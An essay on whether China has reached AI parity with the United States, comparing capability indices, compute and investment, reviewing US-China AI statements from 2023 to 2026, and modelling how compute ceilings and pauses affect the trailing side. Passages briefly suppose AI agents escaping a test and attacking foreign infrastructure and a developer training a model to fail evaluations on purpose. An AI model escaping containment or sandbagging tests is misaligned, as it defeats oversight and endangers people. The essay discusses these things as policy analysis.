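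Kimi K3 may well have been near the frontier in the kinds of answers that Arena's users judge and well behind it in cyberattacks. A single date for parity would have to ignore one of those results. The gap may since have grown. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in November that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind because of export controls and American efforts to stop distillation.

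### Percentages, compute and use

Some of the smallest estimates of the gap are percentages. The Next Web (2026) reports that Stanford University's AI Index put it at 2.7 percent in March, when the best American model had an Arena rating of 1,503 and the best Chinese one 1,464. That percentage means very little, because Arena ratings work like chess ratings, in which only the difference between two scores matters. Subtracting 1,000 from every rating would raise the gap to 8.4 percent without making any model better or worse. The 39-point difference means that users would prefer the American model about 56 percent of the time. That lead is small, and it reflects the preferences of users, who mostly don't ask models for the things that worry governments.

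The gap in compute is much larger, though analysts disagree about its size. The leading American companies have about sixteen times as much AI compute as the Chinese ones, according to an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, cited in ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*. This estimate includes compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. McGuire's figure of 2 percent for 2026 implies a ratio of fifty to one, but it covers only new chips made in China. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has used a ratio of only five to one for the two countries.

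The AI Futures Project also argues that national totals are the wrong measure, because a model's quality depends on the compute that one project can use. It estimates that Google has about 15 percent of the world's advanced compute and DeepSeek barely 1 percent. China could therefore catch up by giving one company most of its chips, without making or buying any more. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) calculates that in 2025 Anthropic still spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined.

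The ratio of projected investment falls somewhere in between, at about 7.5 to 1. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026), a compilation of other people's figures, cites a projection that the largest American technology companies would invest $764 billion in 2026 and the largest Chinese ones $102 billion.

Measures of deployment, meaning how widely people use the models, give contradictory results. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* estimates that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. But Chinese models are cheap, and many are free to download, so revenue understates their use. Heffernan notes that they have often led the rankings on OpenRouter, which gives developers access to models from many companies. Airbnb, DoorDash and Coinbase have adopted Chinese models, according to El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias*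 (2026).

| Measure | China's position | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch's index, average since 2023 | 7 months behind | Epoch AI |
| Epoch's index, open-weight models since January 2026 | 4 months, or 8 points, behind | Epoch AI |
| US government tests, April 2026 model | 8 months behind | CAISI |
| US government tests, June 2026 model | 6 months behind | CAISI |
| British cyber tests, open-weight models to June 2026 | 4 to 7 months behind | AISI |
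| Arena user votes, March 2026 | 39 rating points behind | The Next Web |
| Compute of the leading companies | About 6 percent of the American level | ChinaTalk |
| Investment by the largest technology companies, 2026 | About 13 percent of the American level | Heffernan |
| Revenue of the leading AI companies | About 10 percent of the American level | 80,000 Hours |

The date of nuclear parity also depended on the measure, but the United States and the Soviet Union could at least agree on what a launcher was and roughly how many there were. In AI, analysts disagree about the numbers even when they use the same measure.

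### What a lag of seven months means

How much better the leader's models are depends on both the lag and how fast models improve. If the measured capability doubles every four months, as McGuire says, a seven-month lag is 1.75 doublings, so the leader is 2^1.75, or about 3.4, times as capable. If it doubles every seven months, the leader is only twice as capable.

The next table holds the lag at seven months for a year. The starting scores are invented, but the first row uses Epoch's rate of 14 points a year.

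| How the measure grows | Leader and follower now | Gap now | Leader and follower in a year | Gap in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 points a year | 160 and 152 | 8 | 174 and 166 | 8 |
| Doubles every 7 months | 100 and 50 | 50 | 328 and 164 | 164 |
| Doubles every 4 months | 100 and 30 | 70 | 800 and 238 | 562 |

In the first row nothing changes. In the other two the ratio stays the same but the absolute gap grows quickly. If a capability's doubling time falls from seven months to four, the ratio also grows, from 2 to 3.4, even if the lag stays the same. Such a speedup may have happened in cyber tasks in 2026. AISI found that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had substantially exceeded its earlier estimates of the doubling rate, though it could not tell whether this was a new trend.

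A constant lag can therefore mean either a stable gap or a widening one, which makes it hard to apply the parity-first and pressure views to China. In the same year, officials in Beijing might conclude from the lag that China is keeping up and should wait, or from the absolute gap that it is falling further behind and should negotiate.

The size of the gap may also matter less than what the leader can do with it. If a capability lets a country break into its rival's networks, getting it two months late could be serious. But a year's lag may not matter if both countries' models can already do the task.

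### What hides the true position

Epoch dates a model from its public release. ChinaTalk argues that this makes the American lead look shorter than it is, because Anthropic and OpenAI often hold back their best models for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk adds about two months to the lead to account for this, but that figure is one writer's guess. A government could also keep its best model secret, which is much easier than hiding a missile silo.

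Once every model answers nearly every question correctly, a test can no longer separate them. In CAISI's results from July, all five models scored between 95 and 100 percent on three sets of competition mathematics problems. Judged on mathematics alone, they would appear to be at parity. On a harder test of translating software from one programming language to another, Mythos Preview scored 80 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 42. As more tests become too easy, the average gap across them will shrink whether or not the follower is catching up.

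Chinese companies learn from American models by distilling them, buying training data later and more cheaply, and following published research. According to ChinaTalk, past trends suggest that a sixteenfold advantage in compute should give the United States a lead of about thirteen months, and distillation may recover about half of it. Without American models to follow, China might be thirteen or fourteen months behind instead of six or seven. The estimate of distillation's effect is based on scarce evidence, and Chinese officials reject some of the accusations behind it. In July, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model, The Decoder reported. The Chinese embassy called the charges entirely unfounded, according to Heffernan.

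If the estimate is roughly right, the United States may be able to take away part of China's progress in AI by restricting access to American models, which it could not do with Soviet silos. Any definition of parity has to account for that difference. Anthropic argues that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of twelve to twenty-four months by stopping both distillation and evasion of export controls. The company competes with Chinese developers and would benefit from those measures, so its forecast warrants some caution. Still, Beijing has good reason to ask whether parity would last if it depended on access to a rival's products.

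**Developers' own reporting.** DeepSeek's published results implied that V4 Pro was about two months behind the frontier, while CAISI estimated eight. CAISI's estimate is more credible because it fixed its list of tests before seeing the results, and some of the tests were not public, so developers could not have trained models on those answers. But CAISI belongs to the US government, which also has a stake in the result, and outsiders can't rerun the private tests.

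### What each government seems to believe

American officials usually describe a short but definite lead over China. David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, said the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China", as quoted by 80,000 Hours. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in response to the Kimi K3 assessment that the model remained behind the best American models.

The Chinese government's own estimate is harder to find. The closest is *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state-owned China Daily that put the performance gap at around 3 percent in October, the lowest on record. That is compatible with Sacks's estimate, since a model can score 3 percent lower and still arrive seven months later. But readers could draw very different conclusions from the two estimates about who would be bargaining from weakness.

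Neither statement is good evidence of what its government believes in private. Sacks was arguing that every month counted, so he had a reason to make the lead sound fragile. American AI companies have similarly used competition with China to justify moving fast, according to El Financiero. China Daily writes partly for foreigners, and a small gap makes Chinese industry look good. A trailing power may exaggerate its strength, as Khrushchev did with his missile claims. Outsiders can, however, download and test many of the Chinese AI models.

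If the statements do reflect private beliefs, Beijing might think it was close enough to equality to demand equal terms while Washington still thought it had a lead worth protecting. The two sides would not have reached parity under the definition that requires both to judge themselves equal.

### Would enough be as good as equal?

Wu suggests that China may negotiate once it trusts its nuclear weapons to survive an attack, even if its arsenal does not equal its rivals'. A similar standard of sufficiency for AI would avoid the problem of measuring equality, but a government would still have to decide what its AI had to be sufficient for.

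Chinese models may already be good enough for ordinary business. El Financiero describes a test by Bloomberg Businessweek in which seven American and Chinese models each built an online coffee shop. Most of the sites worked perfectly. The job cost $11.91 with Kimi K3 and $48.99 with Anthropic's Fable 5. The test shows that a customer may not need the best model, though one easy task can't show that the models are equal.

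Security is a harder case because the standard rises with each improvement in the enemy's models. A country has enough AI for cyber defence if it can find and repair flaws in its own software before an enemy uses them, and a model that can do that in January may not be able to in July.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), propose a kind of sufficiency that doesn't depend on the quality of a country's own models. They argue that a state with a large enough lead in AI could dominate its rivals, or lose control of its system and endanger everyone. Its rivals would see either outcome as a threat to their survival and could sabotage the project, first with spies and cyberattacks and, as a last resort, by bombing data centres. Since each government knows this, none can safely try for dominance. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the mutual assured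 destruction of the Cold War, and think it already describes the relationship between the major AI powers.

On this argument, China can be secure without parity in models as long as it has enough spies, hackers and missiles to stop an American project it finds intolerable. It could therefore safely negotiate limits while behind.

The main objection is that a government may not know when to act. Under nuclear deterrence, governments threaten to retaliate for an attack that everyone can see, but a government would have to sabotage a dangerous AI system before its rival finished building it. If it waited too long, the rival would already have succeeded, and if it acted too early, it might start a war over an ordinary product. It also could not be sure the sabotage had worked, since a developer may keep copies of a model elsewhere.

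Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang anticipate part of this. They recommend that governments state which projects they would consider destabilizing and how they would escalate, and that they open their projects to mutual inspections, which AI could help carry out. A supporter could add that the largest data centres are hard to hide, and that a threat can deter even if it might fail.

I find this only partly convincing. Rivals can see a data centre but not the quality of the model inside it. If a company keeps a model private for two months while capability doubles every four, its lead is about 1.4 times what rivals would judge from its public models. Inspections would help, but trailing powers have often resisted them, and in AI the leader would also have to let a rival see its most valuable work. The argument gives a good reason to think that sufficiency in AI could come before equality, but it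 doesn't provide a way to tell when a country has reached sufficiency.

### A measure both sides might accept

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers when an agreement to cap training compute should be relaxed. He wants any condition for relaxing it to be accurate (it reflects the real level of risk) and verifiable (everyone can tell when a developer or government has met it), but finds that these aims usually conflict. Measures of parity have the same problem, since an index of capability comes closer to what governments care about, while a count of chips or data centres is easier to check.

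A count of large data centres would be the closest equivalent to a count of missile launchers. Each government could estimate the other's total from satellite images and power use, then compare it with an official declaration. But the count would measure computing capacity rather than what AI systems can do, and it would miss whatever Chinese companies gained by copying or by renting chips abroad. Beijing might also dislike a measure that showed it so far behind, though it might accept such a measure as the basis for equal ceilings.

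Joint testing would give better evidence of capability. The British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 together, but they are allies and the model came from a third country. A Chinese-American version would have to correct an imbalance, because the United States can measure Chinese models much better than China can measure American ones. CAISI could download GLM-5.2 and run it on its own servers without asking anyone in China. It also tested American models with some of their safeguards switched off, to see the most they could do. Chinese testers can normally use those models only as the companies sell them, with the safeguards on.

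The two governments could each write half of a secret set of tests and run the full set on both countries' best models under the same conditions. They would agree more readily on the results of a few specific tasks than on an overall score. Whether a model completes all 32 steps of the simulated network attack is almost as definite as whether a missile silo exists. In the joint assessment, Kimi K3 completed all the steps in one of ten attempts, and the best American models did so in six or seven. A developer could still train a model to fail on purpose or submit one that was not its best, so each side would need some access to the other's unreleased work.

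Such tests could show that both countries had reached a particular dangerous capability, which may be enough for an agreement about that danger. They would not show that the countries were equal in AI as a whole, so for a broader limit the governments might find it easier to agree on an end date than on a test score. Finke notes that a fixed time limit is the easiest condition to verify, and the 1972 launcher freeze was set to last five years. A trailing power that doubted the other side's measurements would still know when it could bargain again.

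## What China has agreed to on AI while behind

Chinese companies have trailed American ones in frontier AI for as long as the two governments have discussed it. During that time, China has issued or endorsed several statements on AI. The strong form of the parity-first view implies that China would have refused any agreement with the United States, while the weak form implies only that it would have refused any that limited what it could build.

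The two governments often describe the same meeting differently, and sometimes only one of them reports an agreement. So a promise that appears in both governments' texts is much better evidence than one that a single official mentions on television.

### Statements and talks, 2023 to 2025

Xi Jinping announced China's Global AI Governance Initiative at a forum in Beijing on 18 October 2023. In it, China asks developers to keep AI under human control and proposes testing systems according to their risk. In the same document, China claims an equal right for every country to develop AI and opposes "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the AI supply chain. The United States had tightened its export controls on AI chips the day before the announcement.

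Two weeks later China signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in Britain, along with the United States, 26 other countries and the European Union. The signatories agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and promised to work together to understand the risks. They did not promise to build less or to let anyone inspect their models. Since the declaration committed China to little and refusing would have made it stand out, its signature is weak evidence of how seriously it took the danger.

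Biden and Xi agreed that November to hold government talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 but reached no agreement. The White House called the talks candid and constructive, and said the Americans had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese foreign ministry also called them constructive, but said its side had taken a stern position on American restrictions and wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI. The ministry's account supports McGuire's report that the Chinese delegation complained about chip controls. American officials had said beforehand that they would not negotiate over those controls, so we can't tell whether Beijing would have traded safety promises for chips.

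The next agreement came in Lima on 16 November 2024, when Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the statement. In May a State Department official had publicly urged China and Russia to make this commitment, as the United States, Britain and France already had. In September China had attended a conference in Seoul on military AI but declined to endorse its closing document, which was broader than the Lima statement and had the support of about sixty countries.

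China probably gave up very little by making the Lima promise. It stores most of its warheads away from its missiles, so it had little use for a system that could launch them without human approval. The promise also put no limits on the AI models China could train.

Premier Li Qiang presented a Global AI Governance Action Plan and proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. The plan covers risk assessment and sharing information about threats, but much of it concerns spreading the technology through open-source software, computing infrastructure and help for poorer countries. Dodge and Hochberg think a fast follower could use the organization to gain technology and slow the leader. The plan supports the first possibility much better than the second, because it aims to spread AI more widely and proposes no cap on anyone's models.

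### Three summits in 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) announced that the two countries should build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026), from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, found few major new deals. Technology scholars were a little more positive. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) credited the meeting with a more pragmatic approach to AI. *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, from Stanford University's DigiChina forum, praised the start of new institutions for dealing with the countries' mutual vulnerabilities.

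I know of no AI rule that came out of the May summit, but the two governments were already making concessions to each other on technology. As DigiChina describes, Washington eased its controls on some AI chips, including Nvidia's H200, and Beijing suspended its export controls on rare earths until November.

The first AI dialogue of Trump's second term took place in New York in September, a few days before Xi's state visit to Washington. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American side and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side. China's Commerce Ministry described the dialogue as part of the two countries' economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The weekend's agenda also included trade and rare earths, according to 凤凰网's *美财长：美方愿与中方讨论人工智能“共同风险* (2026), which relays an Axios story. In that story, Bessent said he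 was willing to discuss shared risks and how to keep the two countries' systems from splitting apart. He expected to cover both open-weight models and closed ones, which stay on their developers' servers.

Bessent and He were much more senior than the officials who had met in Geneva, so they could settle more. But they were also bargaining over tariffs and minerals, which made it easier for either side to link AI safety to trade.

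On 25 September, the last day of Xi's visit, the White House announced two results, and Beijing confirmed them the next day. Both texts, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), describe a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House said the next exchange would take place "by November", and Beijing said "in November".

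The American and Chinese accounts also use different names for the technology. The White House said the two leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese text still calls it AI. The difference is a reason not to rely on one government's account of what the other accepted, even though the name itself hardly matters.

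The incident channel resembles the hotline that Moscow and Washington set up in 1963, but both sides knew roughly what counted as a nuclear emergency. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that nobody had explained which AI incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to report. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether an incident meant a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who would be at each end of the channel.

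The article also cites the researcher Christopher LaRoche's example of how the channel could be used. Suppose an American company's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into Chinese infrastructure. Beijing would see an attack from American servers, and Washington would need to convince it that nobody had ordered one. A quick message could help, but China would have to decide whether to believe it. The sender would also have to admit that it had lost control of its system, which a government might prefer to hide. This is the channel's main drawback, and it would affect the country with more accidents more often.

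Bessent expected the dialogue to go further. On 10 November he said the two countries would exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This exchange would still leave each government free to release whatever it wanted.

### The Shenzhen understanding

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions, but his description of the agreement varied, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. He first said humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and later that no major military operation should be launched without a human involved.

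These rules differ greatly. If a general orders an attack by 500 drones and each drone picks its own target, the attack satisfies the rule about launching major operations because a human launched it. But it would break the rule about any military decision unless someone approved each target. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report, notes that the American government had not explained which rule it meant.

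The Chinese account is vaguer. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which relays the state news agency Xinhua, Xi said the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Centrum.cz notes that the Chinese foreign ministry did not mention specific limits on military systems. Xi had used almost the same words about human control in his 2023 initiative, so this statement doesn't confirm that he made a new promise about military AI.

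No written statement released after the talks contains the understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. On the same day, Trump and Xi issued a text with Vladimir Putin, published by Xinhua as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). Its four points cover reform of the United Nations, fuel supplies, the International Criminal Court and nuclear risks, but not AI. Russia would have had to agree to anything in that text, so the omission means little by itself. But the American and Chinese presidents could have issued a sentence of their own, as the two countries' presidents did in Lima.

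I think Trump and Xi probably discussed the subject and agreed in general terms. Bessent had no obvious reason to invent this, and it fits what Xi has said for years. But Bessent's account is much weaker evidence of a Chinese commitment than the 2024 nuclear statement, which both governments put in writing.

聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news item, reported that the two sides had set the second round of the dialogue for 27 November, but named no source for the date. I know of no report that the meeting took place.

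### What kind of agreements these were

| Date | Item | Who proposed it | Type | Means of checking | Cost to China's effort to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Global AI Governance Initiative | China | Rule of conduct | None | None |
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Britain | Rule of conduct | None | None |
| May 2024 | Geneva talks | Agreed by Biden and Xi | No rule agreed | – | None |
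| November 2024 | Human control of nuclear use | United States | Rule of conduct | None | None |
| July 2025 | Action plan and World AI Cooperation Organization | China | Rules of conduct and a new forum | None | None; could spread technology to China |
| May 2026 | Beijing summit | Agreed by Trump and Xi | No AI rule known | – | None |
| September 2026 | AI dialogue | Announced jointly | Exchange of views | – | None; China might learn testing methods |
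| September 2026 | Incident channel | Announced jointly; Bessent pressed for it | Rule of conduct | None announced | Very small |
| November 2026 | Human involvement in military decisions | Not public | Rule of conduct | None announced | None for building models; possibly some for military use |

None of the nine items limits AI capabilities. China has not accepted a cap on compute, model size or chips, or even a pause before release. No item has an announced way to check compliance, and none would have slowed a Chinese company trying to match an American one.

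The Shenzhen understanding comes closest to making China give up something. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military wants to use AI to make decisions faster than its enemies. A rule that made officers approve every strike would remove part of that advantage. But it would restrict how an army uses AI without limiting how good the AI may become, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether an officer had really made a decision or just pressed a button. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* found no public explanation from either government of how anyone would monitor compliance.

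China made agreements with the leading power in 2024 and 2026, knowing that it was behind, which refutes the strong form of the parity-first view for AI. A defender could reply that these were only political promises and that the strong form was always about binding treaties. That version can't be tested, because China has had no binding treaty on AI to refuse.

The weak form remains untested. To test it, Washington would have to offer a capability limit that it would accept itself, and it has made no such offer in these talks. Trump seems less interested in limits than Xi. In September, The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that Xi urged safeguards at the White House while Trump resisted curbs. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported the same pattern in November. VOA quoted Trump in Shenzhen as opposing "any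 form of globalist regulation".

That doesn't mean Xi would accept a cap. Asking for safeguards is easy when the other leader is known to dislike them, and Xi proposed no numerical limit for Trump to accept. Khrushchev's disarmament plans were at least specific enough for Western governments to calculate what they would lose.

The record is mild evidence against the slow-the-leader view. Its defenders expect China to seek rules that delay the leader, but China's two main proposals contain no delay, and Bessent was the one who pressed for the incident channel. The terms view fits most of the items, since each country faces the same rule and both acknowledge the danger. But it doesn't easily explain why China turned down the Seoul document, which would have applied to everyone and required little. Perhaps Beijing distrusted a text that American allies had drafted, or disliked its broader scope.

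Xi went ahead with the AI discussion in Shenzhen three days after Washington tightened its chip rules. He could have cancelled it over the rules, much as China suspended nuclear consultations over Taiwan in 2024. He may have been responding to pressure, but he conceded no more than he had before the new rules. Supporters of the pressure view can say that China still expects to catch up and that the pressure is not yet strong enough.

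Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, another American think tank, told The Straits Times that Trump's confidence in the American lead gave him more leeway to approve talks. Chan still considered an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". A country confident in its lead may be willing to talk but see no need to accept limits.

### Was China after chips or safety?

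Sceptics think China attends these talks to gain technology and relief from chip controls. Their best evidence is the Geneva meeting, where the Chinese side used part of a short discussion of AI risk to discuss American restrictions. The 2023 initiative and the 2025 plan also include requests for open access to AI technology. Since September 2026 the AI dialogue has been part of the trade consultations, where Beijing can offer rare earths and farm purchases in return for chips. Chinese developers could also learn something about building better models from an exchange of testing methods.

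The timing in November also fits this reading. Two days after the new chip rules, Xi broke decades of precedent by greeting Trump at the airport. In The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero said China needed to stop a "spiral of additional export controls". Xi could agree to a friendly sentence about keeping AI under human control without giving anything up, and doing so may have helped.

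If China wanted relief, though, it had received little by the end of the year. 蕭 reports in *商務部：美「商業風險提示」顛倒黑白 對中國法規污蔑抹黑* that on 1 December China's Commerce Ministry accused Washington of using the new rules on chips and rented compute to suppress Chinese AI. Chinese companies had placed few orders for the H200, the best Nvidia chip they could buy with a licence. Reuters reports that Bessent attributed this to their efforts to build their own chips. He had an interest in making the controls look firm and China look far behind, but if he was right about the orders, Beijing was not simply trying to buy as many American chips as it could. It may still have wanted better ones, or access to foreign data centres.

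The favourable reading is that Chinese leaders share some of the concern about dangerous AI, as their domestic rules suggest. Since August 2023, China has required companies to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the public generative AI that could influence opinion. These rules delay Chinese companies, and no foreign government asked for them, so they show that Beijing will accept some disadvantage to its own industry for a purpose it cares about.

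China's AI rules are meant mostly for political control. The accompanying technical standard lists violations of "core socialist values" first among the risks that companies must test for. The 2023 measures also exempt models that companies don't offer to the public, so a laboratory could train a dangerous system without being subject to them. The Shanghai AI Lab's tests for extreme risks and the Chinese safety framework that warns of self-improving AI are better evidence of a shared concern about dangerous AI, though neither is a law.

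China's domestic AI rules are also weak evidence of whether it would accept a treaty. Beijing can reverse them whenever it likes, as Khrushchev could with his troop cuts, and it doesn't have to show the United States how they work.

Both motives could be present, and sceptics and optimists can explain most of the record equally well because so little of it required China to give anything up. Beijing's response to the first serious accident with a Chinese model would be better evidence. If it used the incident channel to report an accident that Washington had not yet noticed, it would be giving up secrecy and some prestige for the sake of safety, with no chips in return.

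## Which American AI offers would lock in China's disadvantage

Washington has not publicly offered a mutual limit on AI capability. It has proposed an incident channel and an exchange of testing methods. Before the September talks, it also suggested that AI companies in both countries "police themselves" and share information to prevent cyberattacks, according to a Reuters report cited by the Center for American Progress. China could accept all of these without giving up any growth in compute or capability.

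### What Trump and Bessent have said about limits

On 8 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," according to the Center for American Progress. Washington had not offered China a pause, so Bessent was predicting how China would respond to one.

On the day he received Xi at the White House, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is", that China agreed, and that the Justice Department was a sufficient guardrail. The Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges ‘human control’ over AI* (2026) interpreted this to mean that Trump did not intend to negotiate limits on development.

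Bessent then told Axios that the two countries could agree on what AI models must not do, and that he was confident Beijing would accept this. But he thought they probably did not need to share information about what their models can do, according to the Russian newspaper Moskovsky Komsomolets. A capability limit would be very hard to run without that information.

After the Shenzhen summit, Trump sounded more open. Frudd (2026), in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*, reports that he spoke of "joint guardrails" and said he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but ruled out any that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". But he gave no details, and moderate safety regulations could easily be rules of conduct. Bessent said the same week that the United States "must stay ahead".

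The firmest American limit applies to China but not the United States. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule on renting advanced chips abroad. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), exporters now need a licence to send such chips to any data centre in the world that gives companies from China and certain other countries more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts that amount at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. Data centres that already serve such companies have 90 days to get a licence.

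The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reports that Chinese companies have been training models in data centres in Malaysia and Thailand. The rule should therefore slow them if Washington enforces it. The rule would also affect any later agreement, because a ceiling's value to China depends on how fast China can grow towards it.

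### What each kind of limit would do to the gap

In this invented example, the leader can put 10 units of compute into its largest training run, and the follower can put in 1. The follower triples its compute every year. The leader stays at its limit in every row but the first.

| Offer | Leader after two years | Follower after two years | When the follower draws level |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement, and the leader also triples yearly | 90 | 9 | Never |
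| Freeze at present levels | 10 | 1 | Never |
| Both cut by half, then frozen | 5 | 0.5 | Never |
| Equal ceiling of 10 | 10 | 9 | 2.1 years |
| Equal ceiling of 10, but chip controls slow the follower to 50 percent growth a year | 10 | 2.25 | 5.7 years |
| Equal ceiling of 10, and the leader sells the follower 3 units at the start | 10 | 10 | 10 months |
| Ceiling of 10 on the leader only | 10 | 9 | 2.1 years, then overtakes |

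Under an equal ceiling, China would draw level in about 2.1 years, the time it takes to grow tenfold by tripling each year (3^t = 10, so t = ln 10 / ln 3).

A freeze would keep the ratio at 10 to 1, just as the American proposal of 1964 would have preserved a large American lead in missiles. The follower might still prefer a freeze if both sides would otherwise triple their compute each year, because the ratio would stay at 10 to 1 anyway and the absolute gap would grow from 9 units to 81 in two years.

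Proportional cuts also keep the ratio, and they could leave the follower with too little compute to train a useful model at all.

An equal ceiling looks fair and gives China a chance to catch up, but the chip controls could take away most of that chance. In the example, they increase the time China needs to catch up from 2.1 years to 5.7. If they stopped China's growth completely, an equal ceiling would in practice be a freeze. A ceiling on training runs would also leave the leader with more chips in total, which it could use to run many more copies of its models. Beijing would therefore have good reason to ask about chips before agreeing to any ceiling.

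Trading chips for AI limits would answer that question, but Washington has shown no interest in doing so. *The Trump-Xi truce stops at AI; who gets caught in the middle?*, an opinion piece in The Business Times, notes that chip controls were not on the September summit's agenda. It argues that governments can trade tariffs and rare earths but not AI capability, because both sides think it determines their relative power. A trade would also have a sequencing problem like the Baruch Plan's. Washington could not take the chips back if China later left the agreement, so it would probably want to deliver them in stages, and China would have to trust it to keep delivering.

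Limits mainly on the leader would seem to suit China best, but ChinaTalk doubts they would help it as much as the example suggests, because Chinese companies make much of their progress by following American ones. If American companies held back each new model for an extra six months, Chinese companies would have to wait six months longer to learn from it. This weakens the slow-the-leader view a little. ChinaTalk still expects limits on American companies' compute or methods to shrink the United States' lead, but probably not eliminate it.

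The effect of a pause above a capability threshold depends on where the threshold is. If it lies between the two countries' best models, the leader stops at once and the follower can catch up. If it lies above both, the leader reaches it first and has to wait. If it lies below both, both countries stop where they are and the gap remains.

### How published designs treat the trailing side

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a very low, equal ceiling on AI training in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that considers superintelligence (AI far smarter than humans at every mental task) a threat to human survival. Their draft would ban new training runs above 10^24 operations (single steps of arithmetic) and require approval for runs above 10^22.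 It would also restrict research on better algorithms and monitor all but the smallest groups of AI chips. The United States and China would run the agreement together at first.

The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, so a Chinese company has already trained a model above the ceiling. By rough arithmetic, 750 H100 chips running at half their peak speed would reach the ceiling in about two weeks.

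Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". It would give up the lead the United States might have built later, but it less clearly gives up the current one. Companies could keep using existing AI, so American companies could keep running models that no Chinese company would be allowed to match with a training run of the same size. Better algorithms might let smaller runs catch up, but the draft restricts research on those too. The halt might last decades. In return, China would no longer have to fear an American superintelligence, and that could matter more to it than closing the present gap. A supporter of the terms view would expect Beijing to consider the offer seriously if it believed in the danger.

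*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses a mathematical model to estimate how long a mutual pause could last. In the model, the follower starts six months behind and gets about 81 percent of its early progress from knowledge spreading from the leader. That help fades as the gap closes, so the follower would need twelve months to catch up with a leader that paused alone.

If both countries pause, the gap between them stays the same. In Gan's model, both gain because a catastrophe becomes less likely and development costs fall, while each keeps its share of strategic control. An analyst who thinks trailing powers refuse limits until they reach parity would dispute that last assumption, since a follower may not be content with its present share. Gan takes each country's preferences as given, so the model can't show whether China would sign.

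Gan's example does show why a signed pause might break down. Both countries keep adding chips while their models stand still, so the longer the pause lasts, the faster a follower that cheated would reach the leader's level. Catching up would take 12 months at the start of the pause but only 5.74 months after two years. In month 18.9, the catch-up time drops below about 6.9 months, and enough monitoring to deter cheating then costs more than the agreement is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend the pause to month 31.8, still short of the five years the AI Futures Project has proposed. Doubling it would rule out a pause from the start.

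Gan also finds that a pause is harder to maintain when the two countries are more alike. A follower six months behind but with as much compute as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. On this argument, waiting for parity in compute would make an agreement harder to keep, even if it made China more willing to sign. The numbers are illustrative, and the model leaves out the danger of showing inspectors too much. Freezing chip stocks as well should stop the catch-up time from shrinking, but it would also lock in the leader's advantage in compute.

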